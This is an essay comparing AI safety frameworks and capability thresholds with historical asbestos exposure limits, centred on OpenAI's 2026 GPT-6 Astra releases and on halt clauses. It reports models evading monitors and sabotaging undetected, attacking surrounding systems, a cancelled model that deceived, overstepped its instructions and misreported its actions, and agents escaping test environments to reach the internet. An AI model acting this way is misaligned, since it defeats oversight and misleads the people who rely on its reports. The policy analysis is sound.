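On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls and let the rest continue.

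Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting. The company had also imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the threshold as reasons for slowing down, so it is hard to say how much delay either would have caused alone, but the company linked the pause of 7 August directly to the threshold. Anthropic reported nothing comparable when its models crossed its own thresholds.

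OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra, which is consistent with the halt clause if the controls it announced on 7 August amounted to the missing Critical standard. Outsiders could not check whether they did, because OpenAI had not published such a standard beforehand. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. The company disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

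OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Astra had a perfect score on one automated benchmark. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and also had experts assess the model. Both the test and the expert assessment uncovered previously unknown security flaws. In the same post, OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The company had already decided that the model could go on sale by the time it formally decided that the threshold had been crossed, and it released the model two days later.

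### The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using the model and against the model acting without permission. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the released model's tests and safeguards, lists measures for each stage.

During development, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra and monitored every task in which the model used tools. The monitors could alert staff, who could then stop the work. OpenAI also required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and limited access at first. In August the company estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

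For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more reliably and added classifiers to detect abuse. It also made the model respond more cautiously to high-risk accounts. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later. A separate monitor could halt a customer's task if Astra appeared to be exceeding its instructions.

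In the published results, Astra did clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High for cyber capability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests written to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test that left out the classifiers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also designed a test of whether a model would attack surrounding systems when it could not solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

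Astra had become better at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read for signs of bad intent. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. The findings came largely from tests that included such instructions, and overall Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that not observing failures does not show that a model is reliable, partly because models can recognise tests.

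### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and was expected to be much better at working without supervision. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it later that day. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive by the company's standards and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

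So OpenAI stopped the release under a separate alignment standard. It did not attribute the decision to a capability threshold, and a Critical cyber rating alone could not have prevented the release, since GPT-6 Astra had the same rating and was already on sale. The alignment standard was new. In August, OpenAI had said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, under an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

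The framework was still relevant because it lists "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception as one argument a developer might use to show that a dangerous model will not cause severe harm on its own. Dishonesty matters more in a model with Critical cyber ability, because the company has to rely on the model's own account of what it did. The capability threshold therefore gave OpenAI a reason to care about alignment, but the framework did not specify how much deception was too much. OpenAI set that limit itself, and it also ran the tests and made the decision.

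OpenAI still held back a finished product. Unlike the Canadian asbestos exporters, it named the product and gave its reason. The cost was limited because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, much as British manufacturers could give up blue asbestos and keep selling white.

OpenAI announced a halt to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but did not promise to delete the model or stop using it in research. In November, the company described it as one of several models it had held back when it needed more time to meet its standards. By then, OpenAI was moving customers to a successor.

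OpenAI published early guidelines for safer training on the day it cancelled the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, the kind of structured argument regulators expect for an aircraft or nuclear plant. OpenAI called a full safety case an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

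### GPT-6.2 Astra's ratings and safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A headline in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* gives the model's ratings as Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and self-improvement. The Critical rating required safeguards during development as well as before release. The High rating for self-improvement added no conditions for release, because the framework requires only security measures at that level.

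On 18 November OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes's summary, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Researchers train models without live internet access and have teams of models try to escape. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

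OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This breach came about two months after the Hugging Face incident. In November, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

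In November OpenAI also began letting outsiders into the company to assess its safeguards and its models' alignment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR and three other groups as the first assessors.

### Whether stricter requirements slow releases

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed. It can cite several stoppages in 2026.

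| When | What stopped | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks following the July incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Securing the research systems |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Possible Critical cyber capability |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned training run | Safer training conditions and more evidence of alignment |
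| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model's access to the internet |
| October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

The release dates show how much this delayed customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the pace that month as "breakneck". OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, on 5 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

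If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October as planned, customers would have had an improved model four to eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Instead they got one, GPT-6.2 Astra, after roughly eight to thirteen weeks. The cancellation delayed the next upgrade by two months at most, and perhaps by only a few days. GPT-6 Astra reached the public 27 days after OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical, and some of that time would have been spent on ordinary preparation.

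OpenAI's claim is therefore probably true, but the delays lasted only weeks. The dates cannot fully confirm it, because nobody knows how many models OpenAI would have released under looser rules. Faster research could also hide the effect. If AI is helping the company build models more quickly, stricter tests might add a month to each release without lengthening the gap between releases.

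## Who sets the limit, who measures and who may change it

OpenAI defined the cyber threshold that Astra crossed, ran most of the tests, and decided when the safeguards were good enough for release. No asbestos company had that much formal control over a legal dust limit, although some strongly influenced the evidence behind it.

Writers who compare AI to asbestos usually have a different comparison in mind from the one made here. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) reports a warning from its director, Jonathan Zittrain, that badly done AI in health care could resemble asbestos because the harm would be widespread and slow to show. In Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), Cory Doctorow applies the comparison to AI-written software, which he thinks companies will regret building into everything. Bjarnason's *AI and Asbestos* comes closer to controlled use. It likens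 people who admit AI's harms but want to keep its good uses to the campaigners against asbestos bans, who talked about cheap car parts and water purification. None of the three discusses exposure limits or capability thresholds, so anyone comparing the two has to draw on separate literatures on asbestos and AI policy.

### The six cases side by side

| Case | Who set the limit | On what evidence | Who measured |
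|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2-fibre limit, 1968–69 | A hygiene society made up mostly of industry doctors and scientists; the government adopted its figure | Asbestosis at one factory in Rochdale | The factory's owner |
| Canada's export policy, from 1995–96 | Each importing country, through its own dust rules | No common evidence on customers' plants; studies of chrysotile's lower potency | Nobody named; exporters relied on customers and local officials |
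| France's ban, 1997 | The French government; the WTO upheld the ban | INSERM's review of disease in exposed workers | Nobody had to, since a ban has no permitted level |
| Anthropic's weapons threshold, 2023–26 | Anthropic, with advice from METR | Threat models, quick biology tests and an inconclusive laboratory trial | Mostly Anthropic |
| Anthropic's research threshold, 2026 | Anthropic | A forecast of its own rate of progress | Anthropic, with METR as an invited outsider |
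| OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, 2026 | OpenAI | A benchmark, a test built from recent software flaws, and expert assessment | Mostly OpenAI |

### Authors and measurers

In all three AI cases, the company that wanted to continue wrote its own limit, whereas asbestos producers had to persuade someone else. British manufacturers negotiated with officials in 1930, the hygiene society's figure had no legal force until the government adopted it, and Canada's exporters relied on rules that other countries had written. A company that writes its own limit can tighten it quickly. British officials refused when unions asked for wider dust controls in 1931, but OpenAI adopted a stricter alignment standard in August 2026 without needing anyone's agreement. It can drop the standard just as easily.

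*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that developers should not have this authority. It relies on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only estimate a risk, and society's representatives should decide how much of it people will accept. By that standard, the hygiene society overstepped in 1968 when it decided that it was acceptable for 1% of workers to develop fibrosis. But it stated the figure, and the government could have rejected it.

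*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on what AI policy could learn from the regulation of toxic substances, gives as its main lesson that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". The hygiene society's limit, for example, assumed that only fibrosis counted. If the society had used OSHA's later estimates and held cancer deaths to the same 1%, the limit would have been about 0.3 fibres per cubic centimetre instead of 2. In 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences advised regulators to keep estimating a risk separate from deciding what to do about it, so that nobody could pass off a policy choice as a scientific finding. At OpenAI, a single advisory group both judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do next.

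Several AI developers also tie their standards to one another's. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power and aviation in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They point out that Google DeepMind may justify releasing a model because it adds little to the risk from rival models, and that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. Canada's asbestos exporters had a similar problem, since their standard was weakest where the customer's national law was weakest.

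A fibre count is crude, but a second technician can repeat it, and an inspector's presence does not change how the fibres behave. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* contrasts AI with mature fields in which the thing being assessed cannot subvert the assessment. Outsiders also cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them in. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all twelve scored zero. Developers therefore keep control over both access and reporting, as Turner & Newall did with Doll and Peto.

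Companies can shape research without censoring it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites work by Abdalla and Abdalla showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from, or worked for, a big technology company. Such ties affect which questions researchers ask and how soon others hear the answers, but they don't make the findings wrong. Doll began his Rochdale study at the asbestos company's request and still found the excess of lung cancer.

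### How the limits changed

Legal limits on asbestos mostly tightened. The American limit fell from 12 fibres to 0.1 in 23 years, and Sweden and Quebec also cut theirs. Existing AI commitments have more often loosened. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared, or moved to a less prominent or non-binding place. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If those count as changes too, weakenings make up just under half of the total, which is a fairer summary of the overall trend.

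Zhu also checked whether readers could find each change in the developer's own account of the revision. For 64% of substantive changes, they could learn either nothing or only that something in that area had changed. The figure was 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for automated research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The percentages are approximate because Claude models did much of the coding and no second person repeated it independently. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to conceal anything, since the people who write such accounts may just be more eager to describe what they have added.

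xAI's revisions show why timing matters. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them.

The contrast with asbestos is partly between law and voluntary promises. OSHA did not lose sales when it cut the dust limit, whereas a developer can lose sales by tightening its own limits. The asbestos industry's voluntary commitment did not tighten either. Canada's promise to supply only compliant customers disappeared from the ministry's reviews. A company can also weaken its written promise while improving its practice. Anthropic had far better protections against misuse in 2026 than in 2023, when its written promise was strongest.

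Governments have begun to regulate how developers revise their frameworks. California requires large developers that change their framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice requires an account of how and why the framework changed. Zhu objects that neither requires a list of every changed commitment, and recommends one. Anthropic has published marked-up texts for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

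### How much risk remains, and for whom

Because an exposure limit can yield an estimate of deaths, anyone can compare it with the risks that people accept elsewhere. Khlaaf and West quote Starr's proposed upper bound for nuclear power, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. By OSHA's estimates, a worker exposed to 2 fibres for 45 years faced an average yearly risk of

64 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 45 = about 14 in 10,000,

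or fourteen times Starr's bound. At today's American limit of 0.1 fibres the figure is just under 1 in 10,000. Starr had the general public in mind and not workers, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how lenient the old limit was.

Nobody can calculate how much risk a capability threshold allows. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance, surveys the risks that other industries tolerate for accidents killing at least 1,000 people. The proposed maximums range from one such accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. IAPS thought that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that, but nobody could be sure because Anthropic had not stated a probability. IAPS suggested that a government or industry body should standardise the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues later scored every developer they assessed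 below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

The remaining risk from asbestos fell mostly on workers, first in mines and factories and later on building sites in other countries. Some of them at least had a union to represent them. An engineered pandemic or a large cyberattack could kill people who have never used an AI model and whose governments have no say over the developer. The developer's employees and investors would face the same danger, but they would also have received most of the profit.

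### The legitimization charge

Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a group that assesses how developers manage risk, criticized Anthropic's policy in 2023, soon after it appeared. He argued mainly that other industries already had a better method. In standard risk management, a company states the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept, searches systematically for what could go wrong, and reduces the risk until it can show that it has met its own standard. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, expects a reactor design to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

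Developers had started from capabilities instead. One proposed danger sign was a model that could make most people with a life-sciences degree as capable of developing a biological weapon as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked why it should be most of them, and whether it would be acceptable if the model could do this for only a tenth. Nobody can answer that without a stated level of acceptable risk. He had a similar complaint about Anthropic's use of "unlikely", which could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

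Campos also objected to clauses that let a company go ahead with something dangerous because a more reckless competitor would otherwise get there first, since every developer thinks of itself as one of the better ones. He thought the name "responsible scaling" was misleading too, because it implies that a company will keep building larger models and can do so responsibly. Canada's term "responsible use" likewise assumed that asbestos would stay in use and could be used responsibly. Campos suggested calling the policies voluntary safety commitments. He predicted that companies would push governments to adopt a weak version, and that governments would struggle to tell it from a strong one.

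A dialogue from the same period, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, contains a more personal version of this worry. One speaker feared that the policy would get critics "off of Anthropic's back" while its hardest part, the standards for ASL-4, was never written. The speaker also expected to lose influence as more safety researchers joined the companies, and so thought it important to object early. The worry was reasonable, since Anthropic reached ASL-3 in 2025 without having specified ASL-4 safeguards, and the 2026 rewrite abandoned that way of setting requirements.

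Later critics have gone further. Coggins and colleagues suggest that developers' voluntary commitments may partly be a way to avoid outside regulation. Khlaaf and West, who are mainly concerned with military AI, accuse developers of "safety revisionism", which means using engineering terms such as "safety case" without their original meaning. In their view, this lets companies appear to meet established standards that they have replaced with their own.

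Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve developers low scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%; the median was 18%. Nine developers scored zero on looking for previously unknown dangers, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so inexperience cannot explain all of the shortfall.

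Campos co-authored the paper behind these scores, and its criteria build on his earlier proposal. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers scored only what the documents contain, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, not the February 2026 rewrite. Even so, Campos's original complaint about missing risk levels has held up well.

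### Whether frameworks keep expansion going

Critics have good evidence that developers write limits they can accept, but it is much harder to show that these limits cause expansion to continue. Six companies that promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published them when Stelling and colleagues did their scoring, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never promised one. All of these companies kept developing models. Exposure limits also contributed little to the growth of the asbestos industry, as world production had already passed 3 million tons when the British society proposed its 2-fibre standard in 1968.

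Controlled use of asbestos mattered more once Western customers were leaving and Canada needed an argument against bans in France and Britain. So if developers' frameworks prolong AI development, they probably do so by weakening the case for restrictions, and they would matter most when governments were seriously considering restrictions.

Critics who say the frameworks weaken the case for stricter laws rely largely on the documents' wording, which cannot show how legislators or voters react to them. Anthropic's policy did not protect it from the Future of Life Institute's condemnation in November 2026, and OpenAI's framework did not stop California's attorney general from announcing a lawsuit. But a legislator who finds a detailed private scheme already in place may copy it rather than ask whether companies should be building such models at all. Nobody can observe what laws governments would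 have passed without the frameworks.

### What frameworks have achieved

The other speaker in the 2023 dialogue replied that once a company has written down when it would stop, outsiders can argue that the policy is inadequate, and employees can point to it when they object to a decision. Much of the criticism since then supports this. Zhu could count weakened commitments only because companies had published them, whereas Tweedale had to learn how Turner & Newall influenced the Rochdale studies from papers disclosed in litigation decades later.

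Frameworks also give staff a deadline. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI delayed some work on Astra until the security controls were ready. Both companies might have built these protections anyway, but probably later and with less money.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits developers' frameworks with informing binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. In 2023, a reader told Campos that putting such policies into law would make stricter laws easier to pass later, and that Campos's pessimism depended on believing there would be no time for a second attempt. California has since required large developers by law to have frameworks, but it is not yet clear whether stricter laws will follow.

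Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) find in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to supervise one another, and it worked unusually well. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that federal regulators could still revoke a plant's licence, and that the threat of tighter rules helped keep the companies compliant. Canada's asbestos exporters faced no comparable threat over what happened in their customers' factories.

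### Where the comparison breaks down

Asbestos had made many workers ill before most limits on it existed. Merewether examined sick workers before Britain wrote its 1931 rules, and the hygiene society ignored lung cancer 13 years after Doll had found an excess of it. Catastrophic harm from AI is still mostly a forecast, although models have already escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. To their credit, AI developers set thresholds before anyone had died from the harms those thresholds cover. But they also lack the kind of evidence that eventually corrected the asbestos limits, so the first clear sign that a threshold is too high may be a catastrophe.

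Casper and colleagues argue that governments should respond to uncertainty by making companies investigate and disclose more, rather than by waiting for better evidence, as some people propose. They say the demand for better evidence has long been used as a delaying tactic, for instance over tobacco and climate change. The early history of asbestos supports them, because Britain had little evidence of harm until its inspectors began to investigate thoroughly in 1928.

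AI developers are also much more open about the danger. Turner & Newall did not want Doll to publish in 1955, whereas Anthropic told investors that it had met its own research threshold, and its chief executive has asked for a law that could stop the company. But AI developers have less to lose by being open. Reports of disease made asbestos harder to sell. A model that is good at finding security flaws is dangerous in criminals' hands but also valuable to defenders, so admitting the danger also advertises the product.

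Developers disclose less about particular failures. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which draws on the history of tobacco, notes that developers know more than anyone else about their models' risks. It warns that transparency alone is not enough, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available.

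The hazard also changes faster with AI than with asbestos. Chrysotile from a Quebec mine was much the same in 1998 as in 1968, so regulators could spend 30 years correcting a limit for the same material. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and small changes can make it more or less dangerous, so better research on one model may be of little help in judging the next.

By the time France banned asbestos, manufacturers could use cellulose or polyvinyl alcohol fibres instead in many products. Advanced AI has no equivalent substitute. Weaker models are good enough for many tasks, but the abilities that make the newest models dangerous are often the same ones that make them useful. A ban would therefore sacrifice more benefits, which makes the argument for regulated use stronger for AI than it was for chrysotile in the 1990s. The argument was also stronger for asbestos in 1931, when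 even the British unions' medical adviser knew of no suitable substitute.

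## Whether the power to halt makes AI thresholds different

The main reply to the asbestos comparison is that crossing an AI threshold can trigger a halt. An employer who broke a dust limit had to clean the air, but the mining and sale of asbestos continued. A developer may have promised to stop training or releasing a model if it crosses its own threshold. The strength of this reply depends on what developers have promised and whether those promises have ever led one to stop.

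### How many halt clauses survive

In December 2025, METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting release and eight with conditions for halting development. That count is already out of date. By September 2026, six of the nine developers with a release clause had published new versions of their policies, according to Zhu's collection of frameworks. Four of the revisions changed the clause or the conditions around it.

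| Developer | Clause in 2025 | Clause after the 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training of a model that needs ASL-3 security until that security is in place; withdrawal of a released model as a last resort | Delay only for a "highly capable" model, in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Development and release acceptable under stated conditions | Similar conditions, with safeguards against misuse expressly required only for external release |
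| Meta | "Do not release" at the High level | "Deploy with mitigations" at the High level |
| xAI | Release only if the model is dishonest in fewer than half the cases in a standard test | A qualitative judgement that the risk is acceptable |

Microsoft and Naver also revised their policies, but the changes Zhu quotes concern how often they review their frameworks or test their models. OpenAI, Amazon, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had issued no new numbered version. So at least seven of the nine release clauses and six of the eight development clauses remained in some form.

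Few developers have deleted a halt clause, but several have made theirs easier to satisfy. Meta's change is smaller than the new label suggests. The old text also required staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new text still forbids external release without strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Meta announced the change plainly in its change log.

Other developers were less open. Zhu traced 60 changes to what a developer promised to do after a given test result, such as a promise to halt. Developers published some account of the revision for 57 of these changes, but in 53% of those cases the account omitted the change or named only the general area. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, as the first response to missing ASL-3 safeguards, with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Pausing training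 became a later step, and Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention the change.

The clauses also differ in what triggers a halt and what the halt involves. In its 2025 text, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, which leaves Microsoft to decide what is sufficient. Magic, which builds coding models, chose a trigger that other people could check. It halts development if its models score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready. But the halt ends when those tests are ready, before anyone has used them to find out whether the model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some frameworks include deleting a model's weights and others only a pause in development.

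Frameworks rarely explain how a company would carry out a stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, finds that OpenAI's framework addresses stopping only by promising to halt further development at the Critical level. It compares this framework with documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and finds that none of the four requires a developer to build in a way to interrupt a system. Developers may be able to do so even where their frameworks don't require it. OpenAI, for example, says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

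### How Google DeepMind words its clause

METR counts Google DeepMind among the developers with both kinds of halt clause, but the company's policy mostly sets out conditions for going ahead. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model approaching one of them goes through four steps:

1. Early-warning tests show that the model has passed an alert threshold, which the company sets below the critical level.
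2. Staff assess how close the model is to the critical level. If they think it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold.
3. If the model has reached the critical level, staff develop safeguards, test them, and write a safety case for the remaining risk.
4. The company releases the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that risk.

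If a model gives hackers enough help to make severe harm more likely, Google DeepMind cannot release it to the public until the fourth step is complete. In the meantime, the company may keep training the model and using it internally without any safeguards against misuse. A model that greatly accelerates AI research needs safeguards for high-risk internal use as well, but not for further training.

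Only the security condition could stop training. The framework recommends a level of protection for the model's weights at each threshold, but the company can proceed if it "otherwise assess[es]" that its security is adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better. Rivals' weaker safeguards can also count in favour of release, so a careless competitor can make both the security and release conditions easier to meet.

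The framework doesn't identify the people who decide. An earlier version named three councils, but a later one replaced them with the phrase about a governance function. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement, partly because it adds lower thresholds for less severe harm and a stricter security standard. But the review finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

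Still, requiring approval before external release is a real barrier. If the reviewers refuse to accept the risk, the model stays inside the company, and nobody has to announce a pause. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a refusal from an ordinary delay.

### Every stop in the six cases

The table covers halts to mining, trade, training, internal use and release. It also includes two promises to stop that nobody is known to have carried out.

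| What stopped | Who decided | Did a written trigger require it? | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British imports of crocidolite, by 1969 | Manufacturers, expecting a strict new limit | No; the limit made use uneconomic | Permanently | Use of chrysotile and amosite; South African crocidolite mining until 1997 |
| Supply to asbestos customers who broke their national rules, from 1996 | Exporters | Yes, unless the customer had a plan | No reported case | Exports |
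| Making, importing and selling asbestos in France, 1997 | French government | Yes, by law | Permanently | A few exceptions; sales to other countries |
| Canada's last asbestos mines, 2011–12 | Owners, for lack of money | No | Permanently | Mining elsewhere |
| Brazil's asbestos mine, February 2019 | Supreme Federal Court | Yes, by court ruling | At least five months | Mining resumed for export |
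| American imports of raw chrysotile, May 2024 | Environmental Protection Agency | Yes, by law | Still in force | Use in existing plants, some until 2036 |
| Anthropic's training or release under its first pause promise, 2023–26 | Anthropic | Yes | No reported case | Training and release |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, summer 2026 | OpenAI | No; mainly a security incident | Two weeks | Sales; other work |
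| Work on Astra without the new controls, from 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Probably, at the Critical level | More than 11 days for some work | Other work on Astra; release on 3 September |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI cited the incident and the threshold | Until 28 August 2026 | Sales; other work |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI | No; a model had reached the internet | 11 days | Sales |
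| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, October 2026 | OpenAI | No capability threshold; a separate alignment standard | Permanently for that model | Sale of GPT-6 Astra; a successor in November |
| General release of new Anthropic models, November 2026 | Anthropic | No | Open-ended | Sale of existing models |
| Wide staff use of one Anthropic model, November 2026 | Anthropic | No | Until further testing and stronger controls | Limited use |
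| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic | No | At least six weeks | Other research; sales |

Controlled use of asbestos also included halts, so the power to halt does not by itself make AI thresholds different. The halts that asbestos producers chose either cost them little or resulted from financial losses. Governments and courts imposed the halts that ended profitable trade.

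OpenAI and Anthropic made all eight AI stops themselves. A capability threshold was probably the direct reason for one of them, on 7 August, and may have contributed to the delay of OpenAI's largest training run. The other six resulted from security failures, poor alignment tests or safeguards the company considered too weak. These stops are good evidence that AI developers sometimes stop, but much weaker evidence that their thresholds make them do it.

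Whether a threshold can trigger a halt also depends on which company built the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of the three leading American developers and found that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, and that Anthropic has no cyber threshold at all. If Anthropic had built Astra, the model's hacking ability would have crossed no threshold in the company's policy. If Google DeepMind had built it, the company would have had to review the safeguards before release but could have kept training the model.

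A halt clause may have worked even if nobody has invoked it, because the prospect of a halt can make people prepare in time. Both Anthropic and the asbestos exporters could say this happened. The best way to check is to see whether the safeguards were in place. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its new classifiers were running, although it had narrowed its security standard eight days earlier. Eight years after the exporters signed their policy, some workers in India, Canada's largest market, were still opening bags of fibre by hand. The evidence that the clause changed behaviour is therefore stronger for Anthropic than for the exporters.

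### When a halt clause matters

A clause is most effective when it is specific, someone without a stake decides whether it applies, dropping it has serious consequences for the company, and the company sometimes acts on it. AI developers have done best on the last condition.

On specificity, Anterola and colleagues complain that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot verify that a model has crossed a threshold. They propose common minimum thresholds that an auditor could check. For cyberattacks, they would estimate the expected harm in a year by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage from each success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts, succeed in 1% of them and cause $5 million of damage each time, the expected harm is

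1,000 × 0.01 × $5 million = $50 million.

If a model raises the success rate to 3%, the total rises to $150 million, with $100 million of that due to the model. Two developers that accepted the same limit on added harm could then compare their models. This would give AI something like the exposure–response curve for asbestos, with similar arguments over the inputs. Anterola and colleagues call their values illustrative and consider the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

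One of Anthropic's remaining promises looks specific but may seldom apply. It requires a delay if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. But Anthropic warns in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether this is the case, and will have to use its best judgement. Since competitors keep their research secret, Anthropic could sincerely conclude every time that the evidence was not clear enough. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the safeguards it now promises regardless of what its competitors do.

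No developer has given the decision to halt to someone without a stake in it. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives normally make the final decision. Embedded evaluators such as METR can now see more and publish some of what they see, which asbestos exporters never allowed in their customers' factories. However, the evaluators cannot stop a training run.

Anthropic's decision to abandon its pause promise in February 2026 is the clearest example of what a developer loses by dropping a clause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment, and that some conclude no developer's safety promises are worth anything. In November, Nolan was still reporting mounting criticism from the AI safety community, and described that community as once Anthropic's closest ally. This loss of trust was not enough to keep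 the clause in place, and critics had no means of reinstating it.

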